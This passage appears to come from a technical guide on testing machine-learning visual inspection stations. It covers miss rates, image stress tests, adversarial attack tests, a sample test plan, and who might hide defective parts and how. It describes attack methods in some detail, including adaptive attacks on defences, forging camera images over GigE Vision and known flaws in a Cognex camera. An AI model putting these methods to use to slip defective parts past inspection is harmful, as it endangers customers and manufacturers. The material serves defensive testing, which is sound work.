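| PatchCore | good cables, 1% above it | 0.891 | about 81% | about 1% |
| ResNet-18, trained with 8 defective images | good and defective cables | 0.904 | 21.9% | – |
| ResNet-18, trained with 16 defective images | good and defective cables | 0.959 | 12.0% | – |
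| EfficientNet-B0, trained with all defective images | good and defective cables | 0.9999 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

PatchCore has the same AUROC in all three rows, but the share of defective cables it misses ranges from 15% to 81%. A model with a higher AUROC can also be the worse choice for a factory. With eight defective training images, ResNet-18 had a higher AUROC than PatchCore but missed more defects.

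A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false reject rate. PatchCore missed 15.2% of defective cables at the threshold that maximises the sum of the share of defective cables rejected and the share of good cables passed. At that threshold it also rejected almost a quarter of the good cables, which few factories could accept. The small numbers of defective images in the table also understate how many were used, because Cho and colleagues chose each threshold using about 1,070 other labelled defective images.

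Accuracy and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, depend on the proportion of defective parts in the test. About 68% of these cable pictures showed a defect. A model that rejected every cable would have had an F1 of 0.81, not far below PatchCore's 0.87.

A single miss rate for all defects can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a test contains 270 dents and 30 hairline cracks, and the station misses 12 cracks but no dents. Its overall miss rate is 4%, but it misses 40% of the cracks. Testers should therefore report the miss rate at the production threshold for each type and size of defect, with the number of parts each rate is based on. The same applies to stress and attack tests. A tester who picks a new threshold after altering the images gives the station an advantage it wouldn't have in production, where the threshold stays fixed.

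### Blur, noise and lighting

A stress test makes the images gradually worse and records when the station begins to fail. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya applied blur, a brightness change and random noise to the test images of their steel-defect classifier. The noise column gives the standard deviation of the noise in grey levels.

| Intensity | Blur radius (pixels) | Brightness multiplied by | Noise | Accuracy |
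|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1 | none | 99.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.88 to 1.12 | 15 | 87.8% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.76 to 1.24 | 31 | 38.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.64 to 1.36 | 46 | 33.7% |

The classifier scored almost perfectly on clean images but lost more than 11 percentage points at the mildest level. The test can't show which change caused the drop, because each image had a 70% chance of receiving each change, and about a third received all three. A factory learns more by varying one condition at a time before combining them, because blur and a weak lamp need different repairs.

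The noise was also stronger than it may appear, because Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya added it after resizing the images. At the needle station, each pixel in the shaft classifier's input covers about 26 camera pixels, and averaging them would reduce random sensor noise about fivefold. Noise of 15 grey levels in the resized image would therefore correspond to nearly 80 in the camera's image, far more than a working industrial camera produces. Engineers should instead add simulated noise to the full-size image and let the station's software shrink it.

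These accuracies also don't measure how many defects would escape. Every image contains a defect, and the classifier only has to name it. Under the prototype's rules, a confidently named scratch counts as minor and the system accepts it, so the dangerous error is a serious defect that the classifier confidently calls a scratch. Accuracy counts this error the same as a harmless mix-up. The system sends uncertain cases to a person, which might have caught many errors on the degraded images, but Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya report the effect of this safeguard only on clean ones. There it caught both of the classifier's errors but sent 88% of the images to a person.

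Software can't imitate every change in a factory. Multiplying all pixel values by 0.9 keeps a dent's shadow in place, whereas a lamp that has slipped by a centimetre may remove it. MVTec AD 2, a 2025 successor to the MVTec AD benchmark with eight inspection tasks, therefore includes test images taken under changed lighting. The MVTec AD 2 paper reports that the detectors tested scored below 60% on average for how well they outlined the defects. At a real station, engineers can dim the lamp, defocus the lens slightly and move parts within the fixture's tolerance, then photograph the test set again.

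General standards leave users to set their own pass marks, such as a factory's maximum miss rate. Part 1 of ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, divides test methods into statistical, formal and empirical. Part 2 covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a given range. As with randomized smoothing, the range around a good part has to be small enough to exclude faint defects. The machine-learning quality guideline from AIST, a Japanese national research institute, includes the stability of a trained model among the qualities that developers should manage.

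### Testing with attacks

An attack test for escapes uses images of defective parts only. It proceeds as follows:

1. Decide what the attacker can alter and what they know.
2. Select defective parts that the station rejects without an attack.
3. Compute a change that brings everything that would cause a rejection below its limit, whether that is several boxes, many patches or all the views of a part.
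4. Round the altered image to whole grey levels and run it through the station's real software, including its cropping and its rules.
5. Count how many parts now pass, separately for each type and size of defect.

Rounding matters when the perturbation budget is small. A change of 0.4 grey levels can affect a network during the calculation, but the software rounds it away when saving an 8-bit image.

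Two free tools cover much of the third step. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Rožanec and colleagues used on the baby soothers, offers many attacks through one interface. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so a tester cannot choose weak settings by accident or on purpose. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that fools the model, and one is a random search that needs no gradients.

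AutoAttack doesn't fit every inspection model. One of its loss functions divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs, so that loss can't be used on a classifier with only two labels, "good" and "defective". A tester can use the difference between the two outputs instead. An anomaly detector has no labels to attack. AutoAttack also doesn't account for rules that combine several images, such as one that fails a needle if three of its 18 shaft images look bad. The tester has to write such rules into the loss.

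If the station has a defence, the attack must account for it, as in the adaptive test of Khan and Krawczyk's detector. Two techniques overcome most obstacles. If a defence is random, the tester averages the gradient over many random draws. If a processing step has no useful gradient, such as one that turns every pixel black or white, the tester uses the real step to compute the verdict and replaces it with a smooth curve to compute the gradient.

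The sample-size table applies to attack tests, but only for the specific attack tested. If 59 attacked parts all fail inspection, this supports a miss rate of at most 5% for that attack on similar parts. The result doesn't extend to other attacks, because nobody can draw a random sample of all the attacks someone might invent.

### When the attack is at fault

A low miss rate under attack may mean that the model is resistant, or that the attack failed to find changes that would fool it. The second case often arises when the model's gradients, which attackers usually use to decide how to change an image, are uninformative. The model is still easy to fool with changes found in other ways.

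A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a classifier's output for "defective" exceeds its output for "good" by *m* = 6. With the standard training loss, the gradient is proportional to

1 / (1 + eᵐ),

which is about 0.0025. This is small, but PGD uses only the sign. Now multiply both outputs by 20. Every verdict stays the same, because the larger output remains the larger one, but *m* is now 120 and the fraction is about 10⁻⁵². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't store so small a number and replaces it with zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't change a single pixel and the model seems immune. An attack that lowers *m* directly, without the training loss, works as well as before.

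Several checks can reveal a faulty attack.

| Check | Suspicious result |
|---|---|
| Compare one step with many | FGSM hides more defects than PGD at the same budget |
| Double the number of steps | The miss rate still rises noticeably |
| Increase the budget | The miss rate stays level far below 100% |
| Allow the full brightness range | Some defective parts still fail |
| Attack through a surrogate | The transferred attack hides more defects than the white-box attack |
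| Try random changes | They hide defects that the gradient attack couldn't |

The check with the full brightness range is especially clear in inspection, because an attacker who can change every pixel by any amount could replace the picture of a defective part with one of a good part. Every defective part should therefore pass. If some are still rejected, the attack is too weak, whatever the defence. PatchGuard and COBRA scored better under attack than without one in some product categories, which is also a warning that the attack may be too weak.

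Passing all these checks doesn't prove that the attack is the strongest possible. A test report should therefore list the attack's loss, budget, number of steps and number of random starts, so that others can try a stronger attack.

### A test plan for one station

This plan uses an example station that inspects metal covers with one greyscale camera. Its model uses a public backbone and rejects covers that score above 0.40. The faintest crack it must catch is 13 grey levels darker than the metal. The station, limits and budgets are illustrative, but the sample sizes follow from the statistics above.

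Before the test, the factory finalizes the model, image processing, lamp settings and threshold. It then tests the model on the following covers, none of which the developers have used.

| Covers | Number | Pass criterion | Supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 299 | no miss | miss rate at most 1% |
| Scratches longer than 5 mm | 93 | at most 1 miss | miss rate at most 5% |
| Scratches of 2 to 5 mm | 93 | at most 1 miss | miss rate at most 5% |
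| Stains | 46 | at most 1 miss | miss rate at most 10% |
| Good covers | 336 | at most 10 rejects | false reject rate at most 5% |

An operator runs each cover through the station three times, removing it from the fixture between passes. A single wrong verdict in the three passes counts as an error. Three inspectors judge a mixed selection of the same covers, and the station has to match their detection rate for every defect type. Each of the five rows carries its own 5% risk of a wrong conclusion, so a station exactly at all five limits has about a 23% chance of passing at least one row.

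Collecting the cracked covers is the hardest part. If one cover in 1,700 has a crack, the factory would have to search about half a million covers to find 299. Instead, it could crack covers on purpose and check under a microscope that the cracks resemble natural ones. It could also test just 59 cracked covers and make the weaker claim that the miss rate is at most 5%.

The second stage uses the 93 short scratches again, together with 93 of the cracked covers.

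| Test | Levels | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Dim or brighten the lamp | 5%, 10% | at 5%, at most 1 miss per group; at 10%, the station raises an alarm |
| Move the cover in the fixture | 1 mm, 2 mm | the same |
| Blur, at the model's image size | radius 0.5, 1 pixel | at the first level, at most 1 miss per group |
| Noise, at the camera's image size | 3, 6 grey levels | the same |
| White-box PGD, 200 steps, 5 random starts | 1, 2, 4, 8 grey levels | none; report the miss rate |
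| Same attack, full brightness range | 255 grey levels | every cover passes, or the attack is faulty |
| Attack computed on the public backbone | 2, 4 grey levels | at 2, at most 1 miss per group |
| File altered after the camera has signed it | 1 pixel by 1 grey level | the server refuses every file |
| Printed patterns and matching paint beside the defect | 59 extra defective covers | no miss |

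The white-box attack has no pass mark because an ordinary model would almost certainly fail, and this station relies on signed images to keep such attacks out. The test still shows which defects the model misses first. It would also be unreasonable to require a model to withstand a budget of 8, which is more than half the contrast of the faintest crack. The row stays in the plan because many published results use that budget.

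If the attack through the public backbone succeeds, the factory can retrain the whole network, choose another backbone, or accept the weakness and tighten access to the image files. The printed patterns have to allow for losses in printing and photography. The 59 covers should carry several different patterns, because results from a single pattern would apply only to that pattern.

During production, operators run ten borderline covers through inspection at the start of each shift and again at unannounced times. If the miss rate for such covers rose to 30%, the model would reject all ten in only 3% of checks, so the check would almost always raise an alarm. A rise to 5% would go unnoticed in 60% of checks. Operators therefore also plot the scores and call an engineer if the average falls by more than 0.05.

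Engineers need to repeat any test that a new lamp, lens or metal finish could affect, and all of the tests after retraining the model. If they retrain because the station missed a crack, the cracked part becomes training material, so the next test needs a different cracked part.

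## What the attacks mean for the number of defective parts shipped

A high success rate in a published test doesn't by itself mean that more defective parts reach customers. For that to happen, someone must have a reason to hide defects, the access the attack requires, and no easier way to get the same parts accepted. The number of additional defective parts shipped then depends on how many defective parts the attacker alters.

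### Who would want a defective part to pass

| Attacker | What they can alter | An easier way to get parts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier with a bad batch | the parts | cover the defects with paint or filler |
| Maker of counterfeit chips | the chip's package and its printed marking | copy the genuine marking more exactly |
| Employee at the factory | images, settings or parts, depending on the job | raise the reject threshold or change a record |
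| Intruder on the camera network | images on their way to the model | resend the picture of a good part |
| Intruder on the inspection computer | images, model and verdicts | change the verdict |

The supplier and the counterfeiter profit from every part that passes, but they control only the parts, so they would need a physical attack and a surrogate model. The counterfeiter has to print a marking anyway and could build a computed pattern into it. An employee or intruder can alter image files, where attacks work much better, but their gain is less obvious. They might want to harm the manufacturer or be working for someone who sells it bad parts.

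Research on chip design describes attacks by both vendors and insiders. Some arrangements of shapes in a chip's layout, called lithographic hotspots, print badly on silicon. Designers can find them with a slow physical simulation or, much faster, with a neural network that treats the layout as an image. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* describes a hypothetical vendor of ready-made layout blocks who wants a poor one to pass the buyer's network, either to save the cost of a better design or to waste the buyer's time. *Bias Busters* (2020) describes a layout designer who wants to sabotage an employer and tampers with the network's training data so that it misses hotspots. *An Illumination Based Backdoor Attack Against Crack Detection Systems*, by Huo, Schmies and colleagues, applies the same approach to a weld-inspection model. At the best settings, a spot of light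 added in software hid over 90% of cracks. Both of these attacks require access to the training data, which an adversarial example does not.

The vendor's attack adds small rectangles like those designers already use to help other shapes print. It computes the gradient for every pixel, adds up the gradients wherever a rectangle would fit, tries the 180 most promising places and keeps the best one. It repeats this until the network accepts the layout, adding at most 20 rectangles. The black-box version tries every place instead and needs only the network's output. On average, the added rectangles covered 0.5% of the layout or less.

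Printing and photography don't weaken this attack, because the vendor sells the layout file itself. But the added rectangles might also repair the hotspot, in which case no defective layout would get through, so the researchers simulated the altered layouts and found that most were still faulty. The last column of the table combines their figures, assuming the vendor alters only the layouts that the network would otherwise catch.

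| Network and attack | Hotspots missed without attack | Attack success on caught hotspots | Altered layouts still faulty | Hotspots that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, white-box | 29% | 99.7% | 84.4% | 89% |
| Large, white-box | 28% | 85.5% | 77.4% | 76% |
| Small, black-box | 29% | 99.7% | 86.7% | 90% |
| Large, black-box | 28% | 93.3% | 77.9% | 80% |

The attack roughly tripled the number of escapes. It couldn't have raised the number much further, because both networks missed more than a quarter of the hotspots even before the attack. Two rounds of adversarial training cut the white-box attack's success rate on the small network from 99.7% to 37.2% without lowering the network's accuracy.

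### Access to the camera and its network

Many industrial cameras send images over an ordinary computer network using the GigE Vision standard. Peri and Wool (2024) showed in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* how an intruder could forge such images. They worked with a test car, but factories also use that type of camera and connection.

The camera splits each uncompressed picture into 263 numbered packets, preceded by a leader packet with the picture's size and time. Peri and Wool's tool can stop the camera with a control command, send forged pictures in its place, and then restart it. It can also leave the camera running and replace a horizontal strip of the picture by sending a few forged packets just before the real ones. Under the standard, the receiving software is responsible for checking that packets arrive in sequence. The camera maker's default software didn't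 check this, while another program reported an error when it received old frames.

Peri and Wool assumed that the camera and the computer shared no secret key, and that the attacker couldn't capture, alter and forward a picture in time. The second assumption would rule out running PGD on the current image, and even adding a universal perturbation to it. A production line with half a second between parts may leave enough time for either attack. But since every part sits in the same position, an intruder on such a line could also cover a scratch with a strip from the picture of an earlier good part, which requires no knowledge of the model.

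The computer can defend against forged pictures by having the camera randomly change the width of each picture by a few pixels. A forged picture then usually has the wrong width, and a forged strip appears distorted. The best attack on a car with this defence showed it a false stop sign for 0.2 seconds, with a 0.2% chance of success, while stopping the car takes about 2.5 seconds. This difference in time would protect a factory less, because a single forged picture may be enough to pass a defective part. Signing each image in the camera is a stronger defence.

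Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, found nine security flaws in a Cognex smart camera that manufacturers use to inspect parts. The camera's software always encrypts passwords with the same key, so someone who records a login can replay it and gain access. A user with limited rights can gain full rights. Any user of the computer that manages the camera can alter the camera's backups, which contain the tasks it performs. If an administrator later restores an altered backup, the camera performs the attacker's version of those tasks.

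Cognex regards the affected models as legacy products and plans no patches. According to SecurityWeek's *No Patches for Vulnerabilities Allowing Cognex Industrial Camera Hacking*, the cameras are still widely used, but an attacker can't reach them directly from the internet and must first get into the factory's network. SecurityWeek calls Nozomi's attack scenarios theoretical. Like the forged stop signs, they show what an intruder could do and aren't reports of attacks on a working factory.

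That network may be easier to get into than it should be. Farmer's *Closing the security loop* reports that inspection systems with networked cameras often run on outdated software. In Vision Systems Design's *Building Cyber Resilient Machine Vision, Part 1*, a manager at MVTec, the software company behind the MVTec AD benchmark, says the company had "never emphasized cyber security", partly because security gave customers no direct advantage over competitors. He expects this to change with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to supply security patches, for at least five years by his account. Manufacturers must comply by December 11, 2027.

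### Changing the threshold instead

An intruder with this much access may not need adversarial examples. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?*, point out that someone who controls the connection to a model can send it any image, and someone who controls the server can change the answer. At an inspection station, the intruder could raise the reject threshold. In the example with ten scored parts, raising it from 0.40 to 0.60 doubled the miss rate. The intruder could also mark a rejected part as accepted in the records and put it back on the line. The transparency-channel trick is one of these simpler methods, because it replaces the image the model receives.

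In reply to their own argument, Gupta and Dasgupta say that an attacker may have only partial control and be able to change the data only slightly. For example, an employee might have permission to write to the folder where images arrive but not to change the station's settings.

The simpler methods may also be easier to detect, so an insider might consider an adversarial example worth the extra work. Raising the threshold affects every part, including the reference parts, and a manufacturer that keeps its settings under version control has a record of the change. Resending an old picture leaves two identical files in the archive, and a serial number in the picture won't match the part. An adversarial example doesn't change the settings and keeps the part's own picture. If a customer returns the part, an engineer who opens the file will see a scratch beside the verdict "good" and will probably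 blame the model.

The argument about thresholds doesn't apply to suppliers, because they can't change the inspection station's settings. But painting over a defect is usually simpler for them than applying a computed adversarial pattern, and paint would also hide the defect from a human inspector.

Gupta and Dasgupta conclude that adversarial attacks don't yet justify much security spending beyond standard practice. They argue partly that faint changes rarely work in the physical world. That argument is weaker for visible patterns, such as the one that stopped the robot arm. Their point about access still holds for most attacks on image files.

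### Counting the extra escapes

The expected number of escapes is

escapes = *N* · *p* · [(1 − *q*) · *m*₀ + *q* · *m*₁],

where *N* is the number of parts made, *p* the share that are defective and *q* the share of defective parts that someone alters. The miss rate is *m*₀ for unaltered defective parts and *m*₁ for altered ones.

Suppose a factory makes 1,000,000 parts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are defective. Its inspection station normally misses 2% of the defective parts, so the factory ships 100 of them. If an attacker alters 1% of the defective parts and the station misses 60% of the altered ones, the factory ships 30 of the 50 altered parts and 99 of the 4,950 unaltered ones, for a total of 129. The table shows other cases.

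| Defective parts altered | Miss rate, unaltered | Miss rate, altered | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | – | 100 |
| 50 | 2% | 60% | 129 |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 149 |
| 500 | 2% | 60% | 390 |
| 5,000 | 2% | 60% | 3,000 |
| none | 2.6% | – | 130 |

Making the attack on 50 parts succeed every time adds only 20 escapes, while extending the imperfect attack to 500 parts adds 261. The number of parts an attacker can reach therefore matters more here than perfecting the attack. In the last row, which has no attacker, a slightly dimmer lamp that raised the ordinary miss rate from 2% to 2.6% would do as much harm as the attack on 50 parts.

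Papers usually report an attack's success rate *a* on images that the model would otherwise get right. The miss rate for altered parts is then

*m*₁ = *m*₀ + (1 − *m*₀) · *a*,

so a miss rate of 60% corresponds to a success rate of about 59%. This holds only if the attack works as well in the factory as in the test and the altered part is still defective.

A supplier cares more about what happens to their own parts than about the total number of defective parts shipped. If a supplier alters 2,000 defective parts and the station misses 60% of them, 1,200 get through instead of 40, but the station still rejects 800. If all 2,000 were in one delivery of 10,000 parts, the customer would reject at least 8% of the delivery and would probably send it back. If they were spread over deliveries totalling 400,000 parts, the 800 rejects would add only 0.2 percentage points to the reject rate.

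The factory can detect large attacks from its own reject counts, but not small ones. If the station also falsely rejects 1% of good parts, it normally rejects 14,850 of the million, and that count typically varies by about 120 by chance. An attack on all 5,000 defective parts lowers the count by 2,900, but an attack on 50 lowers it by 29, which is too small to notice against that variation.

The number of escapes also doesn't show how serious the defects are. The parts that a station misses without an attack tend to have faint defects, whereas an attacker can choose badly damaged ones. For medicine vials or brake components, 30 extra escapes with severe defects could matter more than the 100 ordinary ones.

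### What attacks reveal when nobody attacks

Attacks also provide information about a model's ordinary errors. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) shows how a model's errors on randomly noisy images relate to how far an attacker has to change an image to cause an error.

Take a picture of a scratched part and add random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel. Suppose the model wrongly passes a share *μ* of the noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, as it is for a linear model, the distance from the original picture to the boundary is

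*d* = −*σ* · Φ⁻¹(*μ*),

where Φ⁻¹ is the function from the formula for randomized smoothing. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. That part is a single random number with standard deviation *σ*, however many pixels the picture has. It exceeds 2.33*σ* 1% of the time, so an error rate of 1% puts the boundary 2.33*σ* away.

For a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels and *σ* = 0.05, about 13 grey levels, the picture is 0.116 from the boundary. The noise typically moves it by 0.05 × 224 = 11.2, almost 100 times as far, but nearly all of that movement is parallel to the boundary. If the model's weights are all the same size, changing *k* pixels by one grey level in the right direction moves the picture *k* / (255 × 224) towards the boundary. The attacker therefore has to change about 6,640 pixels, or 13% of the picture, to reach the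 boundary. The table shows that this number rises only slightly as the model gets better at handling noise.

| Noisy copies that pass | Distance to the boundary | Pixels to change by one grey level |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.064 | 7% |
| 1% | 0.116 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.155 | 18% |
| 0.0001% | 0.238 | 27% |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the number of pixels the attacker has to change. One would therefore expect tiny attacks to succeed against a model that makes occasional mistakes in strong noise, and their success is not a sign of a peculiar flaw.

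A successful attack also doesn't mean that the station will fail in normal use. If a working camera's noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels, the decision boundary in this example would be 11.6 standard deviations away, and noise would push the picture across it less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Lighting changes shift many pixels together rather than at random, so engineers have to test them separately.

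### Where the flat boundary fails

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test picture, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1% of its noisy copies, then used PGD to find the nearest error. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network differed most from that prediction, because its nearest errors were further away than its performance in noise would suggest.

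A network for handwritten digits did not follow this rule at all. Adversarial training had made it resistant to small changes, apparently by making it treat each pixel as black or white. In noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, it classified 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Inspection software that converts each pixel to black or white before scoring an image, as in the tests on printed logos, might behave similarly.

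The formula is probably also unreliable for anomaly detectors. Noise tends to make a scratched part look even less like the good parts in the memory bank, so the detector may reject every noisy copy. The formula would then give an infinite distance to the boundary, even though PGD can almost completely reverse PatchCore's ranking of good and defective parts.

Where the decision boundary is roughly flat, testing a model on noisy images is an easy way to check a supplier's claim that it resists attacks. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None improved accuracy on noisy images. Failing this test is a reason to doubt a defence, but passing it is only weak evidence that the defence works.

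Making a model resistant to attacks can also increase its errors under common production faults, such as the loss of contrast caused by a dusty lens or an ageing lamp. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy and most blurred images, but reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% at the most severe loss of contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the heaviest simulated fog.

Suppose adversarial training lowers the miss rate for altered defective parts from 60% to 20% but raises the rate for unaltered ones from 2% to 3%. If 1% of defective parts are altered, the escape formula gives a rise in total escapes from 129 to about 159. The training reduces total escapes only if an attacker alters more than 2.4% of the defective parts.

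Even the file format can affect the miss rate. One ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate on very noisy pictures held in memory, but only 10% accurate on compressed versions that looked almost the same. A factory should therefore test its model on files compressed the same way as those in production.

### Weighting errors by how often they occur

An attack test shows whether a harmful change exists near an image, but the ordinary miss rate depends on how often such changes occur. One way to estimate it is to divide defective parts into groups and calculate

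*m*₀ = Σ *wᵢ* · *λᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the share of defective parts that belong to group *i* and *λᵢ* is the model's miss rate for that group under normal variation. To measure *λᵢ*, engineers take images of parts from the group, vary the position, brightness and noise as much as they vary in production, and count how many of the results pass. A harmful change that normal variation almost never produces adds almost nothing to the total. The figures in this table are invented.

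| Defect | Share of defective parts | Miss rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep scratch | 80% | 0.1% | 0.08% |
| Short scratch | 15% | 2.8% | 0.42% |
| Hairline crack | 5% | 30% | 1.50% |
| All | 100% | | 2.00% |

Cracks make up 5% of the defects but three quarters of the escapes. If a worn tool doubled their share of defects to 10%, and the share of deep scratches fell by the same five percentage points, the overall miss rate would rise to 3.5%. Of 5,000 defective parts, 175 would escape, compared with 129 when 50 parts are attacked, even though the model and the camera hadn't changed.

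The shares are hard to estimate because a factory mostly learns about defects from the parts it rejects. In this example, cracks make up only 3.6% of the defective parts the station catches. Using that figure would give an overall miss rate of 1.6% instead of 2.0%. Dividing the number of caught parts in each group by the group's catch rate corrects the error, but only for defects the factory already knows about.

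This estimate can replace *m*₀ in the escape formula but not *m*₁. An attacker can choose a change that never occurs naturally, so *m*₁ has to come from attack tests.

### When two checks miss the same part

Multiplying the miss rates of two checks, as in the earlier example with a camera and an X-ray, is correct only if their errors are independent. If they are, two checks that each miss 2% of defective parts together let through 0.04%, or two in 5,000. In practice, the same parts are often difficult for both checks.

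The next table adds a second check to the previous example, either another camera model with the same weaknesses or a different kind of sensor that detects cracks well but misses more deep scratches. The original check and both options each miss 2% of defects on average, and their errors are independent within each type of defect.

| Defect | First camera misses | Similar camera misses | Different sensor misses |
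|---|---|---|---|
| Deep scratch | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Short scratch | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Hairline crack | 30% | 30% | 1% |
| All | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Missed by both checks | – | 0.46% | 0.03% |

With the similar camera, 23 of the 5,000 defective parts escape, over eleven times as many as simple multiplication predicts. Nearly all of them have cracks, because both cameras miss 9% of cracked parts. With the different sensor, only one or two parts escape, because it catches most of the cracks that the camera misses.

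An attack can make the errors of similar checks even more dependent. Suppose an attacker alters 50 defective parts and 30 of them fool the first camera model. If the second model uses the same backbone and 80% of those alterations transfer to it, 24 parts escape. If the second check were instead a sensor that the alterations don't affect and that misses 2% of these parts, fewer than one of the 30 would escape on average. If both models receive the same forged picture of a good part, both will accept it, however different their networks are.

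A factory can measure this dependence by running the same defective parts through both checks. If each check misses six of 300 parts and the errors are independent, both checks will miss an average of 0.12 parts. They would both miss two or more parts less than 1% of the time, so finding two is good evidence that multiplying the miss rates underestimates how many defective parts get past both checks.
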